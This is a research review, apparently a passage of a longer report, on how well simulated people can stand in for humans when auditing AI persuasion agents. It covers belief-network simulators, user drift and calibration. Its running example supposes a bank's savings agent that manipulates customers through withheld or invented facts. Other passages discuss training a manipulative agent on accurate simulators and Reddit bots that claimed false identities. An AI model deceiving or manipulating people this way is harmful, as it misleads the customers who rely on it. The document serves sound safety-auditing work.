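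Simulations may also get the order of the strategies' effects wrong, but this is less clear. For several outcomes, the strategies with the largest effects on simulated participants had the smallest effects on people, with correlations of around −0.9. But each correlation is based on only four strategies, and their effects on people differed very little, so the human order may be mostly due to chance.

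Other simulations have produced similar exaggeration. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026), language models with different personalities held 1,080 structured dialogues about politics. The dialogues followed patterns predicted by psychological theory, but beliefs shifted further than in comparable human data. The simulated partisans also had stereotypical views and varied too little within each political camp. This lack of variety would matter even if the average shift were right, because the customers an auditor worries about most may be unusual.

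A simulation can also look more accurate than it is if researchers compare it with people on the wrong measure. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025) reports 400 simulated conversations in which one language model tried to persuade another to eat less meat. Half the targets played a young, progressive woman in a city, and half a conservative older man in the countryside. Their average answers on attitudes and intentions came close to averages from earlier studies with people. But similar average levels don't show that conversation changes people's attitudes and intentions as it changed those of the simulated targets. Averaging the answers of two opposite characters also tends to give a moderate number, even if neither character is realistic.

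One pattern in the meat study did resemble human behaviour. The older man's intention to eat less meat fell during the first rounds and rose after about the third, which Ahnert and colleagues compare to the backlash that persuasion can provoke in people. This is encouraging but hardly a test, because the instructions already described him as conservative and short on empathy for animals. In the pooled answers of both characters, attitudes and intentions had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations that high are rare in data from people, and this one may partly reflect the contrast between the two characters.

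The results also depend on which model plays the target. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Persuade Me If You Can*, had language models persuade one another and found that GPT-4o resisted misinformation over 50% more than Llama 3.3 70B did. They report that their results agree with human assessments from earlier studies. Even so, an auditor testing a dishonest agent would consider the same agent more dangerous with Llama as the customer than with GPT-4o.

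The most likely reason for the exaggerated shifts is that developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable, so a model playing a stubborn person keeps slipping into agreement. The agent's messages can also change who the character is, a separate source of error called user drift.

### A target that responds only to facts

A rational target has the opposite fault. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which a persuader tried to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, the proposals differed in their effects on the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knew all nine effects, and the target knew five. The researchers set up each game so that the target would switch to the persuader's proposal if it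 learned two particular facts, but would choose a different proposal if it learned everything.

In the first experiment, the target was a program. GPT-4o classified each message as giving a fact, asking what the target knew or asking what it valued, and the program then sent a stock reply and worked out its choice. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and only a relevant fact could change its choice. In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers had assigned them, and in the third, people used their own values. The persuader was either a person or OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and in half the conditions the persuader could see what the target knew and valued.

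| Success rate, target's knowledge and values hidden / shown | Rational program | People with assigned values | People with their own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% / 65% | 51% / 66% | 43% / 94% |
| Human persuaders | 29% / 22% | 34% / 35% | 37% / 54% |

When the target's values were hidden, o3 did no better against the rational program than random disclosure would have, but it persuaded about half of the human targets. An auditor who relied on the program would have concluded that o3 was harmless unless it already knew its target's values. The auditor would also have ranked the persuaders incorrectly, because humans did far better than o3 against the program in the hidden condition, but o3 did at least as well as humans when the targets were people.

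Moore, Cooper and colleagues also took the transcripts from the second experiment and worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts. With values hidden, o3 would have succeeded in 2% of games instead of 51%. The human targets made the same choice as the program in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, they did better than the program by the values they were playing. These results don't support reading the gap as the share of persuasion that worked by rhetoric or manipulation. When two options looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader because they had nothing to lose. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 rarely had to ask.

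The human figures are less certain than they appear in the table. In the second and third experiments, the researchers excluded about half of all games because the target's first choice didn't match the values it was supposed to have. The 94% figure is based on 18 games. The difference between 6% and 51% is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

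A rational target is still useful for the narrower purpose of auditing how an agent uses facts. If the savings adviser gets a rational customer to choose the worse fund, it must have done so through the facts it gave, withheld or invented. The auditor can then look for those facts in the transcript without having to judge tone.

### How people changed their minds in PersuasionTrace

A simulated target would have to be easier to persuade than the rational program but harder to persuade than the prompted models. PersuasionTrace, a research platform and simulator released in June 2026, is an attempt to build one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first recorded how people's beliefs change during a conversation, because most studies measure beliefs only before and after.

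Each participant rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the side the participant did not favour, usually in four messages of no more than 300 characters, and the participant rated the statement again after every message. 255 people completed a conversation. Some groups discussed a decision of their own or spoke instead of typing, and GPT-5 persuaded people in these groups too. The control group, who chatted about topics such as whether dogs are better than cats, had only nine members.

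A clustering program searched for typical patterns in one group of 84 people, who had all discussed the statement about social media. It divided them into 44 who hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's side, and 40 who moved by about 44 points. Those 40 moved early, drifted part of the way back and then settled. The average shift across all 84 was about 23 points, which is not typical of either group.

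The two patterns may not be two kinds of people, because the researchers set the program to find two clusters, and it would have done so even if the shifts varied smoothly. They acknowledge that the clusters mainly reflect how far people moved overall. Asking for a rating after every message may also have changed the result, since people who keep stating a number might feel some pressure to stand by it. Repeating the study with half the participants rating only at the start and end would show how much this matters.

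### How the belief network works

The PersuasionTrace simulator represents a person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of statements connected by arrows, with probabilities specifying how belief in one affects belief in another. For the statement about social media, related beliefs include the idea that constant scrolling reduces attention spans and the idea that digital literacy programmes offset the damage. The researchers built 27 such networks without surveying anyone. One language model proposed the related beliefs and the arrows, and another estimated how a randomly chosen American adult would answer each combination of statements.

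When the agent sends a message, a language model splits it into at most five claims. For each claim, the model identifies which beliefs it bears on and rates how strongly it supports the persuader's aim and how far it relies on reasoning, emotion or the speaker's credibility. A formula then updates the network, and a language model writes a reply to match the new beliefs.

The update resembles Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with one belief. Say a customer puts the probability that the bank's fund has low fees at 0.30. The adviser shows her evidence that is twice as likely to exist if the fees are low as if they are not, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

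$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 2 \approx 0.857, \qquad \frac{0.857}{1 + 0.857} \approx 0.46$$

Her belief that the fees are low rises from 0.30 to about 0.46. Her opinion of the fund changes less, because low fees are only one reason to like a fund. Suppose the network gives the statement "the fund is a good place for my savings" a probability of 0.66 if the fees are low and 0.34 if they are not. Her belief in that statement then rises from 0.44 to 0.49.

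PersuasionTrace doesn't ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. It derives the ratio from the language model's ratings of the message:

$$LR = 1 + f u, \qquad f = \frac{\phi}{3}\, r, \qquad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Here $p$ is how much the claim supports the persuader's aim, from 0 to 1, and $r$ is how relevant the claim is to the belief. The force $\phi$ depends on the claim's style and this target's susceptibility to it. This version applies when $p$ is above 0.5. For a claim that works against the persuader's aim, the ratio is $1/(1 + f|u|)$, which lowers the belief.

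If the adviser's claim has a force of 0.9, a relevance of 0.8 and a support score of 0.9, the ratio is about 1.19. The customer's belief that the fees are low rises only from 0.30 to 0.34, and her belief that the fund is good for her savings rises by about 0.01. Several such claims in each message can still add up to a large shift over a conversation.

The formula therefore describes how strongly a message influences someone, not how much a reasonable person should change their mind. That suits a model of persuasion, because people often give an argument more or less weight than it deserves. But the researchers chose the formula without fitting it to the belief reports they had collected, so only comparisons with people can show whether it gives messages the right amount of influence.

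Each simulated target responds to only one style of persuasion: reasoning, emotion or the speaker's credibility. Among 32 people who had the standard conversation, appeals to credibility were associated with slightly smaller shifts, as they were in 750 debates from earlier work by other researchers. In the group of 84, emotional messages were more common in the conversations of people who shifted a lot. These are only correlations, but they give little support for simulating a target that only credibility can sway.

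### How well the simulator did

Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared the belief network with two prompted language models. One received only the statement and its starting belief. The other also received the list of related beliefs, but no formula for updating them.

| Check | Belief network | Prompted model | Prompted model with related beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
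| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not measured |
| Extra movement under bare repetition | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not measured |
| Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders | 6th | 2nd | 1st | not measured |

The human-likeness scores come from a language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each type together with the belief ratings. It scored the belief network slightly above real people, which suggests that the scores reflect the model's own idea of how people talk. The comparison also favoured the network, because its instructions for writing replies gave it a character, asked it to be brief and conversational, and suggested phrases, while the prompted models were told only to reply as the participant. Since GPT-5.4 scored style as well as changes in belief, some of the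 network's 17-point advantage may come from better writing instructions. The 50 human conversations supposedly came from 32 people who had one conversation each, so some may have been counted twice.

The replay test is the most direct comparison with people's measured beliefs. The 84 people who discussed social media had rated related beliefs before and after the discussion. The researchers started each simulator with a real participant's initial beliefs, ran the conversation three times, and measured how far its final beliefs and belief changes were from the human results. For comparison, they measured how well one person's results predicted those of another who had started in a similar position.

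All three simulators did about equally well. The belief network's error was 0.0025 smaller than the plain prompted model's, or a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers call this a pilot result, and it covers only one statement. Every simulator beat the human comparison, but a simulator that always gave the typical answer could do so too. When people differ a lot, the middle of the group is usually a better guide to any one of them than another person picked at random.

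The other checks separate the simulators much more clearly, but there are no human results to compare them with. For the third row of the table, the researchers paired conversations in which GPT-5 argued for a statement with matching ones in which GPT-5 argued against it. The prompted model with related beliefs went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it did not move. A person would be unlikely to show such an extreme difference. But people may well be easier to move in one direction on some subjects, so the smallest gap isn't necessarily the most realistic.

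To test bare repetition, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that sent the same sentence every turn, declaring the proposition true or false. Both prompted models moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, for example, the plain prompted model moved by 0.003 in response to GPT-5 and by 0.89 in response to repetition. The belief network moved less under repetition.

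In the last check, the researchers compared bare repetition with five leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 405 conversations for each persuader and simulator. Repetition ranked second of six for persuasiveness with the plain prompted model as the target, first with the prompted model with related beliefs, and last with the belief network. An auditor using prompted models as customers could therefore conclude that a savings adviser that keeps repeating "this fund is right for you" is more persuasive than one that makes a careful, misleading case, and focus the whole audit on the wrong version.

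The belief network's ranking is more plausible. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, an AI that could make fewer factual claims per conversation persuaded people less, so a persuader that makes none should do badly. But the network's resistance to repetition is largely built in. The language model that splits up messages is instructed not to count an assertion as reasoning, so a bare statement gets little force and the formula barely changes the belief. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it doesn't show that people respond the same way.

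The missing human results would be easy to get. Repeatedly telling a few hundred consenting people that students should wear school uniforms would annoy them more than harm them. Testing all six persuaders on people would also show whether the network ranks the five language models correctly. That matters more to an auditor than where bare repetition ranks, since few companies would deploy such a crude agent.

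For now, the evidence against plain prompted models as targets is stronger than the evidence for the belief network. An auditor of the savings adviser could build a network of beliefs about fees, risk and trust in the bank, but would still have to check it against customers or volunteers who had talked about savings. The network would also miss some of what makes an adviser persuasive. For example, Moore, Goodman and colleagues left out trust that grows over a relationship, and a customer may talk to the adviser for months.

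### A faithful target could train a manipulator

If simulated customers did respond like real ones, a company could use them to make its agent more manipulative. The company would have the agent talk to simulated customers and train it to favor the messages that shifted their beliefs most, using the size of the shift as the reward. After enough rounds, the agent would have learned what persuades people, and no ethics board would have seen the project because no people took part. Belief ratings after every message would help the company as much as the auditor, because they show which message worked.

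An inaccurate simulator gives some accidental protection against its use in training persuasive agents. An agent trained on the prompted models in PersuasionTrace could learn to repeat itself, and would probably be bad at persuading people. Similarly, the persuasion strategies that Doudkin and colleagues selected on synthetic agents had almost no effect on people. Improving a simulator for audits removes some of this protection.

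Moore, Goodman and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that anyone who trains a persuader on such a simulator restrict its strategies, keep people in charge and test it for deception. They have published their code and data, so these safeguards depend on the goodwill of whoever downloads the files. The release probably poses little immediate risk, because in the replay test the simulator was hardly a better guide to people than an ordinary prompted model, which anyone can already use.

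Ahnert and colleagues raise the same concern about their meat-reduction dialogues. They find some reassurance in the idea that people are unlikely to adopt behaviour they fundamentally reject. That may protect someone from an agent that urges murder, but not from the savings adviser, because few customers fundamentally object to a fund with high fees. They also expect people to be harder to persuade than simulated targets, which have a built-in tendency to agree. This becomes less reassuring as researchers correct that tendency.

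An auditor can compare two versions of an agent using several hundred simulated conversations with each, while a manipulator usually needs far more to train one. The holder of an accurate simulator could therefore keep the program private, let outsiders submit an agent for a limited number of conversations, and return only the average shift. Auditors would not see which message caused the shift, so trusted ones might need fuller access. These limits would do little to stop a large bank, which can already learn from its own customers which messages sell the fund. They would mainly hold back people with no customers to practise on, such as new fraudsters.

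## Why an experiment on simulated people can give a false effect

Exaggerated belief shifts don't spoil a comparison between two versions of the savings adviser, as long as the simulated customers exaggerate equally for both. That seems easy to arrange, because the auditor can write a persona, a short description such as "a 45-year-old woman with 5,000 euros to invest", and have one copy of it talk to each version. A real person can't meet version B as if she had never met version A, so studies of people have to compare two groups that are alike only on average.

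But the two copies may not stay alike. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University point out that a persona leaves most of a person unspecified. The language model fills in the rest as it goes along, partly from what the agent says, so two copies of one persona can turn into different people. The researchers call this user drift.

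In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. One coach asks technical questions about his exercise and physical condition, and the other talks about physical activity in general terms. The model simulating him may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second, to make his replies fit the conversation. If the simulated man is happier with the second coach, that coach may be more helpful, or the less active man may be easier to please.

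The model's guess would be reasonable outside an experiment. In the text it learned from, athletes have more technical conversations about training, so a technical conversation is evidence that someone is an athlete. In an experiment, the researcher chose the coach, so the choice is not evidence about the man. Lin and colleagues therefore compare these experiments to observational studies, in which people end up in different conditions for their own reasons and the groups may differ from the start.

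### Two averages that should be equal

Let $L$ be the traits the persona states, $X$ the whole person, including everything left unstated, $a$ the version of the agent, and $Y$ the outcome, such as a belief shift. A randomised trial on people measures

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid L] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid L)\, dX$$

which is the average reaction to version $a$ over a fixed population. A simulated experiment measures

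$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)\, dX$$

The formulas differ only in the last term, which describes the mix of people who fit the persona. In the first formula, that mix is the same whichever version they meet. In the second, it depends on the version because the model infers what the customer is like from what the adviser wrote, whereas a real customer is already cautious or eager when she opens the chat.

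Suppose cautious customers shift 2 points towards the bank's fund and eager customers 12, whichever version they meet. The persona doesn't state which type the customer is. Version A talks about opportunities and growth, and the simulator plays an eager customer 70% of the time. Version B's wording is flatter, and the simulator plays an eager customer 40% of the time. The average shifts are

$$A:\; 0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 2 = 9, \qquad B:\; 0.4 \times 12 + 0.6 \times 2 = 6$$

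The auditor would report that version A moves customers 3 points more than the other version. No real population would show this difference, because each customer reacts the same way to both versions. Running more conversations would only make the estimate of this false difference more precise.

Drift can also hide a real effect. If version B in fact moved every customer 3 points more than version A, its average would rise from 6 to 9, and the two versions would look equally persuasive. Lin and colleagues show that the true effect is the observed effect minus the average bias from drift, and this bias can be positive or negative.

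### Simulated shoppers and the price of groceries

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found the same problem in a simulation that involved no conversation. They showed GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular one. They asked it to fill in details that an experimenter's choice of price cannot affect. When today's price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

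These links are plausible in real shops, where expensive products often have expensive rivals. But they distort an experiment on price, because raising the price of one orange juice may also make the other juices in the simulated shop more expensive. Gui and Toubia put the same purchase questions to about 1,000 Americans, who became less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated shoppers' willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

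### Traits that the conversation cannot change

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use a negative control outcome, which epidemiologists use to find hidden differences between groups. It is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that would differ if the groups contained different kinds of people. For the savings adviser, the auditor could ask each simulated customer after the conversation whether she owned shares before it began. The adviser cannot change the past, so a difference in answers between the versions means that the simulator played different customers.

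A good control must be something that the conversation doesn't affect in real people and that is related to the unstated traits driving the outcome. The customer's eye colour meets the first condition but is unrelated to her appetite for risk. The question about past plastic use that revealed the over-responsive simulated people in the study by Doudkin and colleagues serves as a similar check, although that study compared answers before and after one conversation.

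Let $p_A(z)$ and $p_B(z)$ be the shares of a persona's conversations with version A and version B that end in the answer $z$ to the control question. Lin and colleagues measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between these shares:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z} \left| p_A(z) - p_B(z) \right|$$

It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no overlap. If the control question revealed perfectly who was eager and who was cautious, the distance in the example would be

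$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.7-0.4| + |0.3-0.6|\right) = 0.3$$

Multiplying 0.3 by the 10 points that separate the two types gives the false effect of 3 points. If both types had shifted by 7 points, the same distance would have produced no false effect. The distance therefore measures how far the populations have diverged, and the auditor still has to work out how much that divergence affects the outcome.

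A measured distance is almost never exactly zero, because chance alone makes two sets of answers differ. Even without drift, the distance for a trait that splits evenly will average about 0.10 with 30 conversations per version and about 0.25 with five. The best remedy is to run the same version twice and measure how large a distance chance produces. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) calls such a baseline a precondition for interpreting any difference between copies of a persona.

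### Adding traits to the persona

If the false effect comes from traits the persona leaves open, the obvious repair is to state them. Lin and colleagues do this in rounds:

1. Each persona talks to both versions many times. The auditor then asks for the outcome in one copy of the conversation and the control trait in another, so that neither answer affects the other.
2. The auditor computes the distance for each persona, takes the average, and stops if it is below a threshold.
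3. Otherwise, the auditor asks further copies about other traits that might matter, such as attitude to risk.
4. For each persona, the auditor pools the answers given after both versions in equal numbers, picks one at random, and writes it into the persona for both versions.
5. The auditor discards the conversations and starts again with the fuller personas.

In the example, the pooled answers are 55% eager, halfway between 70% and 40%. Once the personas state who is eager, both versions are tested on the same mix, both averages are 7.5, and the false difference disappears. But the 55% came from the simulator's guesses, and the bank's real customers may differ. If only 20% of them are eager, the true average shift is 4 points. An auditor who has data on the customers should use it to set the mix.

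Lin and colleagues advise against stating every trait of a simulated person at once because long personas cost more to run, can make the model perform worse, and may narrow the range of people it simulates. Gui and Toubia also found that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they stated the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, they described simulated consumers by 14 demographic traits and gradually expanded the list to 30 with measures such as financial literacy and personality. The gap between simulated and human choices narrowed at first and then widened again.

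### Where the repair worked and where it didn't

Lin and colleagues tried their method in three settings, each time starting with personas that had only an age and a sex. One setting was a survey in which simulated people read a statement about either the strain immigration puts on security and public resources or immigrants' contribution to the economy, then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. The controls were race, citizenship, party, ideology and the priority the simulated people gave to five other issues.

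In the other two settings, the simulated person asked an agent for a book or film. The agent had instructions to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably, and after a few exchanges the person rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls were the same four personal traits and whether the person had heard of the title. Most models played 100 personas with 30 conversations per version, but Gemini 3 Flash played only 10 personas with five conversations each, so its results are much noisier.

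| Model | Drift in the survey | Drift with books | Drift with films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | fell | fell clearly | fell clearly |
| Gemma-3-4B | largest at the start; rose, then fell | fell clearly | hardly any at the start |
| Qwen3-30B (two versions) | rose, then fell | responded less than Gemma-3-4B | fell clearly |
| GPT-OSS-20B | fell | little change | hardly any at the start |
| Gemini 3 Flash | fell | fell clearly | no clear fall reported |

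Adding details to the personas made drift worse at first for several models in the survey. Drift rose as Lin and colleagues added region, income, education and marital status, the kind of details that most personas contain. It began to fall when they added religion, and fell further when they added answers to questions about the subject itself, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

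Adjusting for only some of the relevant traits can also increase bias in studies of people, because two biases may have been cancelling out. Suppose version A makes the simulator play customers who are more eager but more distrustful of banks. These tendencies could offset each other, and a persona that stated only the customer's trust in banks would remove the difference in trust and leave the full effect of the eagerness. An auditor should therefore measure the distance after adding each trait and prefer traits that are relevant to savings.

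The estimated effect of the agent or statement also changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. The levelling off doesn't show that the final estimates are right, since it would also happen if the later questions had stopped capturing the remaining drift. Part of the fall in the distance may also come from chance, because a more detailed persona gives more predictable answers, which differ less between sets of conversations. If 95% of the answers to a yes-or-no control question are the same, chance produces an average distance of about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for an even split.

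More capable models may not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues suspect that they drift more, because they are better at inferring a coherent person from a conversation. The two models that hardly drifted with films were the worst at remembering the persona's stated traits after a conversation about books. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey, so the pattern is inconsistent.

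### Drift that the check cannot see

The check detects drift only if it shows up in the chosen traits. Suppose 80% of eager customers and 20% of cautious ones owned shares before the conversation. With the drift in the example, 62% of version A's simulated customers would report owning shares, compared with 44% of version B's. The distance would be 0.18 instead of 0.3. With a control less closely linked to eagerness, the check could miss the drift altogether. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this with books, where party and race hardly differed between conditions for some models even though the estimated effect kept changing.

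The opposite error is also possible, because some of their controls might change in real people. Someone who has just read that border security matters for national security could well give terrorism a higher priority for a few minutes. The auditor would then mistake an ordinary effect of the statement for drift. Race and past share ownership are safer controls. The auditor could check doubtful ones by asking a few hundred consenting people the same question, which exposes them to very little risk if the statement is harmless.

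Refusals can also hide drift. GPT-OSS-20B often declined to answer some of the control questions. Lin and colleagues recorded these refusals as "unknown", so two very different simulated populations would look the same on party affiliation if everyone in both refused to state it.

More seriously, a model can report a trait correctly and still not act on it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one trait in a persona, such as attitude to risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case, changed with it. They tested five models on 477 scenarios and counted a total variation distance above 0.15 as a shift. The unrelated choice shifted in at most 3.6% of scenarios when the persona included a definite preference about it, but in 38% to 76%, depending on the model, when the persona specified no preference.

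One of their experiments closely resembles the savings adviser case. Simulated investors with no colour preference chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt explained that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-loving investors were 95 percentage points more likely to choose that fund than cautious ones were. When the stable fund had the vivid brochure, the difference was 69.5 points. Both figures are averages over five models, two of which showed little or no distortion. But two of the others were badly affected even though they correctly reported the lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time.

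Ren and colleagues changed the persona rather than the agent's words, so their result doesn't directly test the repair by Lin and colleagues, but it does suggest a weakness in that repair. Many bank customers have no firm view on risk or on the bank, and a persona that states this may do little to keep the simulator's answers from shifting with the adviser's wording. Giving every customer a definite view would make the answers more stable, but it would replace the people the adviser might sway most easily with people who have already made up their minds.

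### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer instead to tell the model that it is dealing with an experiment. The usual prompt is ambiguous because it could describe either a shop that happens to charge a high price or an experimenter who sets one. Their prompt states the range from which the price was randomly drawn and adds that the customer doesn't know this. It reduced the error by 1% to over 60%, depending on the model.

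For GPT-4o mini, the more explicit prompt reduced the average gap between simulated and human purchase probabilities from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still very large. Fine-tuning the model on human answers about other kinds of product reduced the gap to 13 points with the usual prompt and 11 with the explicit one. Some of the improvement from the explicit prompt may have nothing to do with randomisation, because it also asked the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert, while the usual prompt told it to be the customer.

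An auditor could similarly tell the simulator that a coin toss decided which version of the adviser the customer met. Gui and Toubia's results don't show whether this would work over a whole conversation, because their model only had to give one answer about a purchase. A model simulating a customer would know about the coin toss but have to write every reply as someone who doesn't.

### Correcting the results with human data

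The other main repair corrects the simulator's output rather than changing the simulator. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) propose collecting human and simulated answers to the same experiment, learning how the simulated answers predict the human ones, and applying that correction to later simulations. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of statistical calibration from heuristic repairs, which use better prompts or fine-tuning to try to make simulated behaviour interchangeable with human behaviour. They argue that calibration keeps the estimates valid under explicit assumptions.

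Persson and colleagues tested the idea on experiments by the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these experiments, one headline was a question and the other was not. Real visitors clicked slightly less on the questions, and the effect among simulated people was only 39% as large. They say that flexible calibration closed the gap. The corrected effects were still only 62% and 68% of the human one, though the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

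Calibration depends on the assumption that an auditor who knows the simulated answer and the person's characteristics could not predict the human answer any better by also knowing which version the person met. User drift can break this assumption. In the example, a simulated shift of 9 from version A and one of 6 from version B correspond to the same human shift. Larger simulated shifts usually did mean larger human shifts with earlier advisers, so a correction learned from them would leave a false difference between the versions in the corrected results. The auditor could discover this by measuring both new versions on people, but would then no longer need the simulation to compare them. Persson and colleagues accept that a new intervention still needs human outcomes.

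### The same customer with the wrong reactions

Even a simulator without drift could give false effects. In terms of the two formulas, persona adjustment tries to hold the population constant but leaves each person's reaction, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]$, as the model produces it. If eager customers really shift 4 points and the simulator makes them shift 12, holding the share of eager customers constant doesn't correct that error.

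A model can also react to wording in ways unrelated to the persona it is playing. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play a cooperation game without a persona. The model cooperated in none of 40 choices at first, and in 37 of 40 after Nakajima replaced and moved one passage in the instructions. Two versions of the savings adviser always differ in wording, so the auditor should also test paraphrases of each version that ought to make no difference to a customer.

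Realistic answers are also poor evidence that a simulator reacts correctly to an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate 59,508 participants in experiments on climate attitudes and behaviour in 62 countries. The models predicted the human answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. Across countries, the accuracy of the models' answers was nearly unrelated to the accuracy of their effect estimates, with a correlation of 0.10.

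The prompting method that best reproduced the control group's answers increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The three models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer models might do better. But an auditor who checks simulated customers only against a survey of the bank's real customers would be selecting a simulator in the same way as in Li and Ji's test, and could end up with one that is worse at showing how the adviser affects customers.

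## Estimating belief change from the text of a conversation

In a saved chat with the bank's savings adviser, the customer is a real person, so the auditor doesn't have to worry that a simulator reacted unrealistically. If the text also showed how much her opinion of the fund had changed, nobody would have to ask her, and the auditor could use the bank's archive instead of running a study.

Raters can judge how persuasive the adviser's messages are, a detector can list the tactics in them, and a forecaster can estimate how much they changed the customer's beliefs. These judgements can disagree. Raters may admire a fluent case for the fund that tells the customer nothing new. She may ignore a false deadline and then change her mind because of one dull sentence about past returns. An auditor who wants to know the adviser's effect needs the estimate of belief change, but ratings and lists of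 tactics are much easier to produce.

### How persuasive raters find it

For its safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI (2024) took archived posts and members' replies from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. It had its models answer the same posts, and human evaluators then rated both sets of replies on a five-point scale. No forum member saw a model's reply, so the only people exposed were evaluators who knew they were judging arguments.

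The score is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI reported scores of about 80% to 90% for GPT-4o and the o1 models, and set 95% as the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion. The 2022 version of ChatGPT scored 38%, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*.

The score measures how often evaluators rated the models' replies above the human ones, but not by how much. If evaluators gave every human reply a 1 and every model reply a 2, the models would score 100%, even though nobody found either side convincing. They would also score 100% if every model reply got a 5. The human replies were also a weak baseline, since a random forum reply may have taken only a minute to write.

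A bigger problem is that the evaluators were rating arguments against views other people had posted, so they had no view of their own to change. Someone who already wants cities to ban private cars may think an argument for the ban is excellent, even though it doesn't change the mind of the poster who opposes it. An auditor could check how closely ratings track changes of mind without showing anyone another AI argument, because the archive records which human replies won a delta. If evaluators rate those replies higher than the rest, their ratings of the models' replies become more informative.

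OpenAI ran the test while its Preparedness Framework still tracked persuasion. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* also includes two persuasion tests with human evaluators, run on a nearly finished version of the model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and no threshold has depended on such a score since. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The document does not explain which of them persuasion failed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still refers to the 2025 version of the framework.

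According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI now relies partly on its latest Model Spec to limit manipulation, but admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect it. The old test could not show whether a model complies with the spec, because a reply can earn a high rating by honest or dishonest means.

### Tactics in the Reddit bots' comments

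A list of tactics distinguishes honest from dishonest means of persuasion. Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label the 1,532 released comments from the Zurich bots, one at a time. The labels covered references to the other person's identity, first-person claims to an identity, appeals to authority, agreement and disagreement, and cues that encourage mental shortcuts.

| Label | Share of comments |
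|---|---|
| Refers to an identity of the other person | 46% |
| Claims an identity for the bot | 43% |
| Either of these | 67% |
| Appeals to outside sources | 75% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 65% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93% |
| Concedes or agrees with something | 73% |

The 67% needs some care because it combines two labels that are not equally reliable. In the published examples, one comment counts as targeting the poster's identity because it mentions teenagers, but the discussion is about whether teenagers seek mental health diagnoses to be fashionable, and the poster may not be a teenager. The 46% therefore probably overstates how often the bots appealed to a poster's identity.

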